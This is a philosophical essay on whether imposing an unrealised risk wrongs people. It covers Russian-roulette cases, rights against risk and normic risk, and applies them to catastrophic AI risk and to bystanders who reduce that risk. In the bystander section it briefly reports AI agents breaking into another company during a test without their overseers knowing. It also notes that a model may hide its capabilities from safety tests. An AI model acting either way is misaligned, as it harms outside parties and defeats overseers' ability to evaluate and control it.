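# Risk Imposition or Harm: Which Wrong Is Prevented When AI Risk Is Reduced

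## What it is to impose a risk, and when a bystander can step in

To impose a risk on someone is to act in a way that creates or increases their chance of being harmed. Drivers impose risks on pedestrians, and surgeons impose them on patients. Moral philosophers disagree about when imposing a risk is wrong, what makes it wrong, and above all whether it wrongs anyone when no harm results.

Philosophers usually discuss risk imposition through a game of Russian roulette. In the version in Smith's (2024) *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, A puts one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the head of B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and B never finds out. Nearly everyone thinks that A did something wrong. Smith thinks that B would also see it as a violation of his rights, and he finds three signs that B would be correct. A's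 pleasure, however great, could not justify the act. B or a third party could permissibly have used force, even extreme force, to prevent it. Punishing A afterwards would be legitimate. Smith treats these signs as good but defeasible evidence of a right.

The example works only if B is asleep. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, tells the same story about two housemates, Shooter and Target, and imagines that Shooter confesses the next morning. Target may become afraid, buy a lock for her door or move out. These are real harms, but they come from her learning about the game. Without them, the case is one of pure risk, meaning a risk that someone imposes, that never turns into harm, and that causes no fear or disruption.

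To wrong someone is to act against what one owes to that particular person. A man who fells the last tree of a rare species on land that nobody owns may act wrongly even though nobody can complain that he wronged them. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (Rowe 2021) mentions two ways to define wronging more precisely. Joel Feinberg holds that one person wrongs another by violating the other's right without justification or excuse. Rahul Kumar holds that one does so by failing to treat the other as someone to whom one owes a justification. Rowe does not choose between them. His opening example is a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian who never notices the car.

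Many risky acts are permissible. Driving to work endangers other people, but Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, grants that its benefits seem to outweigh the danger. The danger is still a pro tanto reason against driving, meaning one that counts but that other reasons can outweigh. Philosophers who prefer to talk about rights draw a matching distinction between infringing a right, which is acting against it, and violating it, which is doing so without sufficient justification. Suppose that a man suddenly falls ill and, with no time to ask, takes a drug that will save his life from somebody else's stock. He infringes the owner's right but does not violate it, because he has sufficient justification. Smith takes this example from David McCarthy. A's game, which he plays for fun, would be a violation if B has a right against risk in the first place. How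 far such a right could reach is a hard question, since even making toast puts the neighbours at some minute risk of fire.

The word "chance" is also ambiguous. In another of Rowe's cases, Beth loads a six-shooter with one round, which she reasonably believes is live, and aims the gun at Adam. The round is a blank. The evidence-relative risk, which is the chance of harm given the evidence available to the person who acts, is one in six. The objective risk, which is the chance given how the world really is, is zero. Rowe thinks Beth wrongs Adam anyway, and Maheshwari expects most people to agree that imposing a risk of this kind is sometimes wrong.

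Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls a similar real case. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, so the objective risk was nil, but the people in charge did not know that at the time.

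### Two views of the empty chamber

On the completed-wrong view, an unjustified imposition of risk wrongs the people exposed to it, and the wrong is complete as soon as someone imposes the risk, whatever happens next. Similarly, the owner of a diary has a complaint against someone who reads it without permission, even if she never finds out and nothing comes of it. A wrongs B by pulling the trigger, even though the chamber is empty. If the gun had fired, A would also have killed B, which is a further and far worse wrong. Maheshwari quotes Tom Parr and Adam Slavny, who write that riskers commit wrongs "when they cast the dice, not just when they turn up snake eyes". Some philosophers, including Claire Finkelstein, John Oberdiek and Adriana Placani, add the risk-as-harm view, that being put at risk can itself be a harm. One can hold the completed-wrong view without it. Rowe, for instance, denies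 that risks are harms but insists that Beth wrongs Adam.

On the harm-based view, a risk wrongs people only if the risked harm happens. Since the chamber was empty, B has no complaint on waking. A may still be reckless, and the neighbours may have excellent reason to take his gun away, but their reason is the death that could have followed, not anything A did to B by pulling the trigger. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work on imposing risks supplied much of this debate's vocabulary, comes close to this view. Bowen notes that she thinks people have no right against risk of harm, although she sees the appeal of one. Her position is not quite the harm-based view, because on an account like Kumar's one person might wrong another without infringing any right.

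### The risk from advanced AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes death or loss of control for all or a large part of humanity. Häggström argues that this risk should be taken seriously because developers may soon build machines far better than humans at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world. Unless developers also give those machines goals that fit human values, the machines may put other goals ahead of human welfare. Besides this loss of control, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes another danger that worries experts, in which people turn very powerful AI into a weapon or use it to make one.

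According to Häggström, the leading AI companies impose this risk on eight billion people and have asked few or none of them for permission. Whether that lack of consent makes the risk wrongful is a separate question. Some insiders describe the situation in the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, said the top companies were gambling with humanity's future. In the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, uses the philosophers' example and calls the current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity".

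The risk from AI can't be calculated by counting chambers, as a revolver's can, and estimates current in 2026 run from about 2% to 70%, though they do not all concern the same event. In May and June the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median AI expert gave it a 5% chance by 2100 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong record of accuracy) 2.4%, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts' figure is 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

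The research group AI Impacts asks published AI researchers a different question, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the 2023 wording quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Researchers answered its latest survey in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. The median estimate was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about one in ten invited researchers replied.

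Some individuals give higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning AI with human values, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts the chance at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

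Others doubt that such numbers mean much. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, thinks an attempt to assemble a deadly enough virus would probably fail. Xing's objection applies to only one route to catastrophe. Khlaaf's is more fundamental, because none of the figures rests on a measured frequency. They are judgements based on thin evidence, so at best they give the evidence-relative risk, and nobody knows the objective risk.

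### Where a bystander can step in

A bystander is a third party who neither imposes a risk nor owes a special duty because of it, such as the neighbour who hears through the wall as A spins the cylinder. AI is a slightly odd case because almost everybody who might intervene is also among the eight billion people at risk. For example, a charity's donors or a voter campaigning for a new law are bystanders in that they don't impose the risk, though they are exposed to it.

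Such people can act before anyone imposes the risk, and if they succeed, no one imposes it. The neighbour can take the revolver away, and in the AI case, bystanders can keep the system from being built or released. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to delay AI systems powerful enough to permanently disempower humanity until developers can build such systems safely. Governments could also stop a single release. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict one on safety grounds by 2030. A government is hardly a pure bystander, though, because it has duties to its citizens.

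It is less clear when an AI developer imposes a risk than when A does. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into another company, Hugging Face. According to Insider.gr, this happened during a test, and the OpenAI researchers running it did not know. A system can evidently endanger outsiders before its release, so for some systems, stepping in "before" may have to mean before training or testing.

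A bystander can also reduce the risk without stopping the act. Outside researchers do this when they find a fault in a system and the developer repairs it before release. In the bedroom example, the bystander would swap A's revolver for one with more chambers. A would still pull the trigger on B, but with a smaller chance of killing him.

Testing belongs here too, though less directly. OpenAI's first framework for testing models before release, from 2023, graded them from low to critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. Häggström thinks such tests do not work, because no finite number of them can cover everything a model will meet in use, and because a clever enough model may hide what it can do. Even a perfect test would change the evidence-relative risk, upwards or downwards, without changing the model, and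 the objective risk falls only if somebody acts on the result. Similarly, telling Beth that her cartridge was a blank would have removed the evidence-relative risk to Adam without changing the gun.

Finally, a bystander can act after someone has imposed the risk. The trigger has been pulled and the chamber was loaded, but the neighbour shoves B out of the way. With AI, this might mean shutting down a system that has escaped its developer's control, or stopping an engineered virus before it infects anyone. If that works completely, the people exposed suffer no harm, just as B suffers none when the chamber is empty.

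Surviving a catastrophe is different because some of the harm has already happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates extinction, permanent loss of civilisation and irreversible disempowerment from a severe catastrophe that leaves recovery possible. Someone who helps the survivors recover may prevent the permanent loss, but not the deaths that have already occurred.

A measure shrinks a risk if it is in place before the developer acts, and intercepts a danger if it comes afterward. A vaccine stockpiled before a release lowers the chance of harm that the release creates. If scientists develop the same vaccine a month after the release, it may save just as many lives, but the developer will have imposed the larger risk.

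### The asteroid

Many of the same measures would make sense if nobody were to blame. A natural risk is a risk of harm that no agent imposes, such as an asteroid on a possible collision course with the Earth, and it can be just as harmful as an imposed one. On a standard account, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Bowen uses this account to point out that a tree blown over by the wind can harm him just as a person dropping a tree on him can. But the wind cannot wrong him, because it has no duties to him. So if an asteroid and an AI system had the same chance of killing the same people, and stopping either were equally burdensome and equally likely to succeed, any difference between a bystander's reasons to stop one and to stop the other would have to come from the fact that somebody imposes the AI risk.

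Which wrong the bystander averts, if any, is a separate question from whether averting that wrong matters over and above averting the harm. A person could believe that an unjustified release of a dangerous system wrongs eight billion people as soon as it happens, and still think that a donor deciding between AI safety and asteroid defence should look only at the deaths each would prevent. Someone who believes that no risk wrongs anyone until the harm arrives could still think it more important to save people from being killed by others than from a falling rock.

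## The claim that people have a right not to be put at risk

The most direct defense of the completed-wrong view is that B has a right not to be put at risk, and that A infringes it by pulling the trigger. The case for this right begins with the signs that Smith finds in the bedroom example: pleasure cannot justify the game, others may stop it by force, and the state may punish A. These are signs of a right because rights usually have such effects. Ronald Dworkin and others compare rights to trump cards because a right overrides certain reasons for acting, however strong they are. The player's own enjoyment is a good example of such a reason. Thomson resisted the comparison but allowed that rights might at least be high cards.

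The permission to use force against A is evidence that A infringed a right, because such permission is rare. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, remarks that people often ought not to be impolite, but that this does not entitle anyone to stop them by force. He suggests that proportionate force and punishment are permissible against acts that impermissibly infringe somebody's rights. Since B came to no harm, the right that A infringed can hardly be a right against harm. A sceptic can answer that a neighbour who wrestles the gun from A is preventing a possible death. Unless punishment is meant only to deter others, it is harder to explain in this way, because by the time of the trial everybody knows that nobody died.

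McCarthy also appeals to consent. A scientist may expose someone to radiation in an experiment if that person agrees, but not otherwise, and people who hold a right typically have this power to allow or forbid an act. More generally, he thinks it would be very surprising if the morality of risking harm had little to do with the morality of causing harm, and any theory of rights has to cover the latter.

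His approach also shows how one could settle whether the right exists. Two people who agree about everything that anyone may or may not do could still disagree about which rights people have, because they could disagree about which list of rights best explains their shared judgements. So the way to test a right against risk is to state it exactly and see whether its implications are believable across many cases.

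### Making toast

In its simplest form, the claim is that people have a right that others not impose any risk of harm on them. McCarthy and Smith call this the Risk Thesis. Suppose A makes toast, and there is a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, that this starts a fire that kills his neighbour B. If the Risk Thesis is true, A infringes B's right by making toast, and so does anyone who drives past B's house.

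If people have a right not to be put at risk, and no right may ever be infringed, then almost every action is forbidden, because almost every action puts someone at some risk. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. According to Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, Robert Nozick was the first to discuss the problem risk poses for theories of rights, and he did not claim to have solved it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked how small a chance of a rights-violating harm is enough to violate someone's rights. One answer he considered was a fixed limit on expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. But the tradition he was working in holds that stealing even a penny from someone violates his rights, so it provides no minimum harm to use as the limit. Even if the limit were a penny and a life were worth ten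 million dollars, or a billion pennies, a one-in-a-billion chance of death would reach the limit.

McCarthy accepts that A infringes B's right by making toast but denies that this is a problem. Nobody thinks that the sick man should have left the drug in its owner's cupboard, so infringing a right must sometimes be permissible. Thomson argues that we can't avoid this conclusion by adding an exception for emergencies to the owner's right, because the man owes the owner compensation afterwards. He would not owe it if the owner had had no right to the drug when he took it.

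McCarthy also takes from Thomson the idea that whether someone may infringe a right depends on how much good it would do and how much it would burden the right-holder. Saving a life is enough to justify taking the drug, provided the owner does not need it to save her own, but the small pleasure of a glass of wine is not. For risks, McCarthy measures the burden by expected harm, so a one-in-ten chance of a harm of ten units counts the same as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a harm of 100 units, or a certain harm of one unit. The greater the expected harm, the more good is needed to justify the risk. Making toast needs hardly any justification. Speeding normally does too little good to be permissible, though it may be permissible for someone driving a critically injured person to hospital. Exposing a person to high levels of radiation without her consent is so dangerous that no benefit would be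 enough, except in cases such as self-defence.

Shelly Kagan thinks that people who believe in rights can avoid paralysis only by adopting a sliding scale, but he does not tie it so closely to the arithmetic. He allows, for instance, that doubling the chance of a harm need not exactly double the good required. Hecht, the philosopher whose project Stockholm University describes, objects that the arithmetic leaves out how much people themselves mind a risk. A cautious person may have a strong interest in avoiding a gamble even if its expected harm is small.

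Even if the scale can be made to work, it seems odd that a craving for toast could override a right. Critics call this the cheapening of rights, and Thomson thought it a good reason to reject the Risk Thesis. McCarthy replies that the discomfort may be left over from the mistaken belief that rights are absolute. He also suspects that people take risks less seriously than they should, and thinks accepting the Risk Thesis might help correct this.

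Smith's objection holds even if rights are not absolute. A person can agree that the sick man may take the drug and still hold that pleasure alone never justifies infringing a right. The only benefit of making toast is a small pleasure. So if making toast infringes a right, either pleasure can justify an infringement or nobody may make toast. The first option weakens the original case for the right, which was that it explained why A's enjoyment could not justify the roulette. The right can't explain that if A's enjoyment of toast justifies the same kind of infringement.

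### What A would owe B

Thomson took compensation to be another good reason to reject the Risk Thesis. If people who infringe rights usually owe compensation, as the sick man does, then the thesis seems to imply that A owes B something after every breakfast, even when B is unharmed.

Nozick described three policies a society might adopt towards a risky activity. It could ban the activity, allow it if people compensate anyone they actually harm, or allow it if they compensate everyone they put at risk. He thought the third policy would make sense if imposing a risk itself crosses another person's boundary, but that it would be enormously expensive to run.

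McCarthy's solution is that a promise to compensate only those who suffer harm already compensates everyone at risk. Suppose A exposes B to a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 dollars. If B is risk-neutral, ten dollars in cash would compensate him. So would a reliable guarantee of 100 dollars if the loss occurs, since he would end up no worse off either way. The guarantee is also much easier to administer. With a one-in-ten-thousand risk, A has to pay only about once in ten thousand times, and neither needs to know the probability.

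The obvious difficulty is that B cannot collect compensation if he dies. Nozick suggested that B could sell his claim in advance to a company that buys many such claims, though he admitted that this would not fully compensate the people who died. The scheme would not work for a risk of killing everyone, because the company's owners would also die.

McCarthy's solution commits him to denying that there is a separate right against harm. If B had that right as well as a right against risk, A would owe him double whenever a risk turned into harm. On McCarthy's theory, to kill someone knowingly is to impose a risk of death with a probability of one. A therefore infringes the same right whether the gun fires or not. The outcome still affects how much A owes and how severely the state should punish him, but it does not add a second infringement. This is an unusually pure form of the completed-wrong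 view, and it is hard to reconcile with the ordinary thought that A would have done B a further and far worse wrong by killing him.

### A threshold

Another response to the toast example is the High Risk Thesis, which limits the right to cases where the chance of harm is above some threshold. Thomson considered this version and rejected it too. Any threshold would be vague, and McCarthy doubts that a theory with a sliding scale needs one.

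A bigger problem is that someone can play Russian roulette on another person and keep the risk below any threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000. In Smith's example, someone loads a single chamber of one revolver and mixes it with many empty ones. A picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at B and pulls the trigger. If there are 100,000 revolvers with six chambers each, B's chance of dying is one in 600,000, so A infringes no right. With enough revolvers, the game is less dangerous to B than a neighbour making toast. But A still could not justify the game by saying that he enjoyed it, the neighbours could still use force to stop him, and the state could still punish him.

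Thresholds also give strange results when one act endangers many people. McCarthy, adapting a case from Dennis McKerlie, imagines a man who has to get rid of a toxic chemical. In Smith's version, A can tip it into a pond he shares with B, who then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure to a harmful dose, or into a river with a million people living downstream, each of whom then has a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those two figures, A infringes B's right by using the pond but infringes nobody's right by using the river. It follows that, other things being equal, A ought to choose the river.

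The river is far more dangerous, though. Each person downstream has a 99.9999% chance of escaping harm. If the risks are independent, the chance that all million escape is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one person is harmed (Smith gives 64%). On average, one person would be harmed, a thousand times as many as at the pond.

The Risk Thesis does better here, because A would infringe one right at the pond and a million at the river. But to conclude that the river is worse, we still have to assume that a million tiny infringements add up to something serious. McCarthy finds that assumption natural but admits that nobody has a clear account of how rights add up. McKerlie thought the only solution would be to give rights to groups, which fits poorly with a theory about what each individual can claim.

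Risks can also accumulate over a series of acts. Nozick noticed that many acts might each be too safe to frighten anyone but dangerous together. A series of AI releases, each under the threshold, could have the same effect. Banning every act would be needlessly strict, but a threshold applied to each one separately would ban none.

### What A is trying to do

Neither thesis explains why making toast is so different from a game of roulette with the same odds. McCarthy discusses a similar pair of cases. Every Sunday he goes for a drive in the country for pleasure and imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on Jones, who lives near the road. Suppose he would get the same pleasure from playing roulette on Jones with one bullet and a million chambers. The risk and the benefit are the same, so his sliding scale should treat the drive and the game alike, but most people would allow the drive and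 forbid the game.

Nozick compared roulette with mining and running trains, which a society might allow for their value even if they are just as dangerous to a passer-by. Smith reads him as adding that such activities are a normal or important part of people's lives, and finds neither suggestion promising. Making toast would be no worse if few people owned toasters, and a game like roulette would not be much better if it were a treasured custom, like the village ritual in Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery*.

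Following a suggestion of Thomson's, McCarthy looks instead to intentions. A driver foresees a small risk to Jones but does not intend it, whereas someone who plays roulette on another person intends to put him at risk. If an intended bad result is harder to justify than one that is merely foreseen, playing roulette could be impermissible even though driving is not.

Smith answers with a case in which A's toaster is broken. A wants a slice of toast, and a third party offers to make him one if he plays low-risk roulette on B. A accepts, though he has no wish to endanger B and may even regret doing so. This seems hardly any better than playing for the thrill. One could object that A does intend the risk, because he uses it as a means of getting his toast. Smith thinks that if so, someone who makes toast in the ordinary way also intends the risk of fire, since he too uses a method he knows to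 be slightly dangerous. This inference is a little hasty, because a toaster would work just as well if it could never start a fire, whereas the third party might not make the toast in return for a game that could never hurt anyone.

Smith's reverse case is harder to answer. A doesn't want toast and switches on his toaster solely to expose B to a minute risk of death. A's intention is terrible, but if B broke A's fingers to stop him, or even just smashed the toaster, most people would sympathize with A. Punishing A would seem vindictive. His motive reflects badly on him, but it does not make switching on a toaster morally equivalent to Russian roulette.

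### Risk as a matter of what is normal

Nozick suspected that any line based on probability would be arbitrary. In a footnote, he suggested basing the line on something other than probability, but added that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of this kind. Smith attempts such a theory by keeping the High Risk Thesis but changing what "high risk" means.

He starts from how people would react if B died. If A had shot B during low-risk roulette, nobody would need a special explanation. The bullet had to be in some chamber, and the one A fired was as normal a place for it as any other. Similarly, any particular set of winning lottery numbers is very improbable, but nobody asks what went wrong when it comes up. But if B had died because A made toast, people would ask whether the wiring was faulty, whether something flammable was next to the toaster, and why A didn't put out the fire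 or raise the alarm.

Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it needs an explanation beyond the action itself. To make this more exact, he ranks possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could go. The most normal worlds have rank zero, the next most normal rank one, and so on. The abnormality of an act harming someone is the rank of the most normal worlds in which the act harms that person, minus the rank of the most normal worlds in which the act takes place. If making toast happens in worlds of rank zero but kills B only in worlds of rank seven or above, B's death has an abnormality of seven. In roulette, B dies in some of the most normal worlds, so his death has an abnormality of zero. The lower the abnormality, the higher what Smith calls the normic risk.

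The right is then a right against others acting in ways that make the abnormality of one's being harmed fall below a certain threshold. With a suitable threshold, A infringes B's right by playing roulette, no matter how many revolvers he mixes together, but not by making toast.

This also removes the puzzle about the river, at least in its original form. If somebody downstream comes to harm in a fairly normal world, that particular person is at high normic risk, and so is everyone else downstream if they are all in the same position. Probabilities do not work this way, which is why the chance of harm to someone could be 63% while each person's chance was one in a million. If the amount of chemical that reaches people ordinarily varies, and the upper end of the range is harmful, then tipping the chemical into the river infringes a million rights.

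Smith keeps the ordinary notion of risk. He thinks probability explains why B is safer with more revolvers, and normalcy explains why no number of revolvers makes the game like making toast. He also offers a tentative reason why rights should follow normalcy. If A shot B, A would be fully responsible whatever the odds had been, but if A's toaster set fire to B's house and killed B, A would not be fully responsible, because the death would be due partly to faulty wiring or something else outside A's knowledge and control.

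### The costs of Smith's proposal

The proposal also has problems. Suppose that high fences and penalties for trespassing keep people away from the river. It would now be abnormal for anyone to swallow the chemical, but a million people live downstream, and Smith allows that the chance of someone being harmed could be as high as before. His right then favours the river over the pond. Raising the threshold to cover the fenced river would bring ordinary activities back under the right. Smith responds that anyone who thinks the river is always worse should stop trying to show it purely from a right against risk. One could compare expected harms instead, but that brings back the problem of low-risk roulette, which with enough revolvers has a lower expected harm than making toast.

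Smith mentions that the two versions of the thesis could also be combined, so that a risk infringes a right if it is high in either sense. This would protect a person who faces a probable harm, even if that harm would need explaining, but it would not help the people behind the fence, since each of them still faces only a one-in-a-million chance.

Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson object that risks add up, whereas on the normic account the risk that someone in a group is harmed is never greater than the risk to its most endangered member. Smith (2026), in *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk*, replies that interpreting the theory in a new way, especially what it means for a risk to be maximal, can avoid their criticisms to an extent. The original account has a related difficulty with bystanders. The neighbour who swaps A's revolver for one with more chambers makes B safer, but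 on that account the normic risk does not change.

It is also unclear how much detail the description of an act should include. "Making toast" rarely ends in a fire, but a fire might not puzzle anyone much if the act were described as "making toast with a frayed cord." Smith accepts that a complete theory would need a principled way of choosing the description. When nobody has done something before, it may be hard to tell what its normal outcomes are.

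### Sufficient reasons

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) makes justification part of the right itself, so that people have a right not to be put at risk of relevant harm by others without sufficient reasons. Everyone also has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. He separates risks that people must be free to impose, because a general ban would restrict their freedom too much, from risks that need special justification, because general permission would do too much damage to other people's well-being. His view avoids trivializing rights, since having an ordinary breakfast need not infringe anyone's rights even slightly.

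A right not to be put at risk without sufficient reason may explain very little. McCarthy makes this complaint about the suggestion that the drug's owner has only a right that others not take it impermissibly, which amounts to saying that taking it is permissible when it is permissible. Steigleder knows that he has to do more than state the right, and he tries to say which reasons are sufficient. His account of those reasons then has to distinguish the toaster case from the revolver case.

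McCarthy assumes that if two people impose the same risk in otherwise identical circumstances, and only one of them causes harm, then either both acted permissibly or neither did. He defends this elsewhere but grants that there is a lot to be said for the opposite view, on which permissibility depends on the actual consequences. Thomson did not endorse that view, though she cautiously suggested that it is very hard to see what is wrong with it. On McCarthy's assumption, someone who claims a right against risk needs a line between permitted and wrongful risks that is already in place when A acts. It must allow A to make toast and forbid him to play Russian roulette on B, whether or not B survives. Normalcy might supply that line, but Smith has only a speculative suggestion about why B should have a right to have it respected, and so about what A has done to B when the chamber is empty.

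## What could make a risk wrong when it does no harm

If A wronged B by playing Russian roulette on him, we need to explain why it was wrong, since the gun did not fire and B slept through it. Philosophers have explained it in two ways, which Maheshwari calls Isolationism and Unificationism. Isolationists find something objectionable in the exposure itself, apart from the death that could have followed. Perhaps A frustrated B's wish to be safe, or treated him without respect. Unificationists think it is wrong to play roulette on B because it would be wrong to kill him, even though A did not kill him. Most existing explanations are Isolationist, largely because the wrongness of killing did not seem able to explain a case in which nobody died.

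### Unwanted risk

The simplest Isolationist explanation is the risk-as-harm view, on which A harmed B after all. Claire Finkelstein argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so anyone who exposes them to one leaves them worse off. In her example, a man fails to repair his plane's engine and flies it with passengers on board. The passengers would rather be on a sound plane. Finkelstein thinks the man harms them by frustrating this preference, and that a safe landing does not undo the harm.

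If she is right, several other questions become easier to answer. Bowen points out that philosophers already use harm to explain when the law may restrict people's freedom, how important a right is, and how much force someone may use in defence of others. Rowe notes that many people also think a wrongdoer owes compensation only to those he has harmed. If A harmed B, these ideas would all apply to Russian roulette without any special theory of risk.

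Bowen objects that frustrating a preference does not always make someone's life worse, just as satisfying one does not always make it better. In his example, Dan wants it to snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but Dan never goes skiing, so the snow does him no good. Bowen thinks preferences about risk are similar. People want to avoid risk because they want to avoid harm, so if the harm never comes, they have lost nothing they wanted for its own sake. He also imagines a woman who does not mind whether she suffers a certain harm, because she would receive full compensation for it, including for any anxiety. It would be very odd if she still objected to the risk of it.

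Some people may dislike risk for its own sake, and Bowen allows that Finkelstein's explanation could work for them. But then Shooter would harm a housemate who dislikes risk itself and not one who simply wants to stay alive, although her game seems equally objectionable in both cases. A newborn on the faulty plane has no preferences about engines, and a thrill-seeker might prefer a faulty one, yet the plane's owner seems to wrong them both.

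The size of the risk the passengers face is also unclear. Finkelstein treats the probability of an event as how often it happens in a class of similar cases, and every passenger belongs to many classes. Suppose that half of the people who fly in planes with this fault die, but only one in twenty of those who fly on a Thursday. A passenger who minds a 50% risk but not a 5% risk would be harmed under one description of her flight but not the other. Ordinary harms, such as the pain of being stabbed in the leg, do not depend on how anyone classifies the event. Finkelstein could reply that the engine affects the danger and the day of the week does not, but she would then need a general rule for choosing the class.

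### The blank round and the bingo machine

Rowe objects to every version of the risk-as-harm view. He uses Joel Feinberg's definition, on which harming someone means setting back her interests, such as her interest in staying healthy. When Beth aims a gun at Adam without realizing that its only round is a blank, the risk she imposes is merely evidence-relative. Rowe argues that such a risk is not a harm, because Beth's estimate of the odds cannot set back Adam's interests. Beth still wrongs Adam, so the wrong must be something other than harm.

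A defender of the risk-as-harm view might say that only objective risks are harms. Rowe answers with a machine he calls Deadly Bingo. Twenty balls tumble in a container, and a gun pointed at Adam fires if number 13 comes out. Adam never notices. Rowe asks when the risk could harm Adam. Building the machine does not harm him, since there is no risk until Beth switches it on. Once a ball has come out, there is no longer a risk, because it is settled whether the gun will fire. So the risk could harm him only while the balls are tumbling.

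Rowe then introduces a perfect predictor who knows all the causes at work and sees that number 13 will not come out. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew of this prediction would pay nothing to stop the machine, and Rowe concludes that the tumbling balls do not affect those interests. Replying that nobody can really predict the balls would make the harm depend on what people know, and so turn the risk back into an evidence-relative one.

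The argument about the machine is weaker than the one about the blank, where Beth seems to wrong Adam without imposing any objective risk. Someone who thinks that risk is itself a harm can say that the guardian has a reason to stop the machine, just as he would have a reason to stop a stranger from reading Adam's diary even if he knew nothing would come of it. Rowe seems to assume that only being shot could matter to Adam, which Finkelstein denies. The test also requires that there can be objective chances in a world where a predictor could know every outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether there can be, though Rowe's opponents share the assumption.

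### Being a target

Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that some risks are harms because of how the person imposing them treats the victim. Her argument concerns people who deliberately raise someone's chance of harm, without consent, in order to bring the harm about. She holds that everyone has an interest in dignity, which means being treated as a moral equal, and that being targeted in this way sets back that interest even if the intended harm never occurs. In her example, a daughter takes aim to shoot her mother from a distance but gives up when a car blocks her view. Placani thinks the mother is already worse off because her daughter has denied her equal worth.

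Heidi Hurd thinks it is circular to call a risk of harm a harm, since a risk is always a risk of some harm. Placani avoids the circle by distinguishing two harms, the affront to the mother's dignity and the death her daughter had in mind. Stephen Perry argues that being put at risk affects only a secondary interest, which people have because of their more basic interest in not being injured. Bowen says something similar about desires. Placani replies that dignity is a basic interest in its own right, and Perry himself lists it as one.

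Rowe accepts that Beth may affront Adam's dignity by acting as if his life were hers to gamble with. But she does this just as much when the round is a blank as when it is live. So if the affront harms Adam, the harm comes from how Beth treats him and not from the objective risk. Placani's account excludes the case of the blank, because it requires the imposer to succeed in raising the chance of harm. Placani could drop this requirement, but then the account would no longer treat risk itself as a harm. This might not trouble a defender of the completed-wrong view, who needs only the claim that one person wronged another.

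Placani's account also fits attempted murder better than it fits the usual game of roulette. She distinguishes people who pursue harm from people who pursue only a risk of harm, such as Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag-racing course to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. She sets cases like Martin's aside. But A, who plays for the thrill and may be relieved when B survives, looks more like Martin than like the daughter. Placani says that reckless and negligent risks can also damage dignity, but she does not try to identify which ones do.

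### Losing safe options

John Oberdiek thinks that A may have reduced B's autonomy. He borrows Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, on which people are the authors of their own lives only if they have enough acceptable options to choose from. Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk is like laying a trap on a path. Even if nobody steps in the trap, walking safely along that path is no longer an option. Similarly, if someone fires at you and the bullet passes your head unnoticed, then for a moment one step to the left would have killed you, so you were less free to move safely than you thought.

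Anthony Sebok, reviewing Oberdiek's article for the legal scholarship website Jotwell, sympathizes with the project but thinks that talk of risk limiting a person's options is metaphorical "twice over". To begin with, when A puts B at risk, A may only make an unwelcome result more likely, without taking away any of B's choices. Oberdiek might mean that A made B's plans more likely to fail, but the plans did not fail. Once the danger has passed, B has the same options as before, and Sebok can't see in what sense A has altered B's autonomy.

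Oberdiek's partial answer is that a risk, like a trap, can make a path unacceptable to use without literally blocking it. A temporary loss of options is also still a loss, even after the danger has passed. Bowen describes a case in which Locker secretly locks one of two doors and Chooser happens to walk through the other. If autonomy requires a range of options that are really available, Locker has reduced Chooser's autonomy, although she never finds out. Bowen adds that not everyone accepts this requirement. On a view he takes from Serena Olsaretti, autonomy depends on how a person arrives at her choice, and Chooser's choice may be fully autonomous because the locked door played no part in it.

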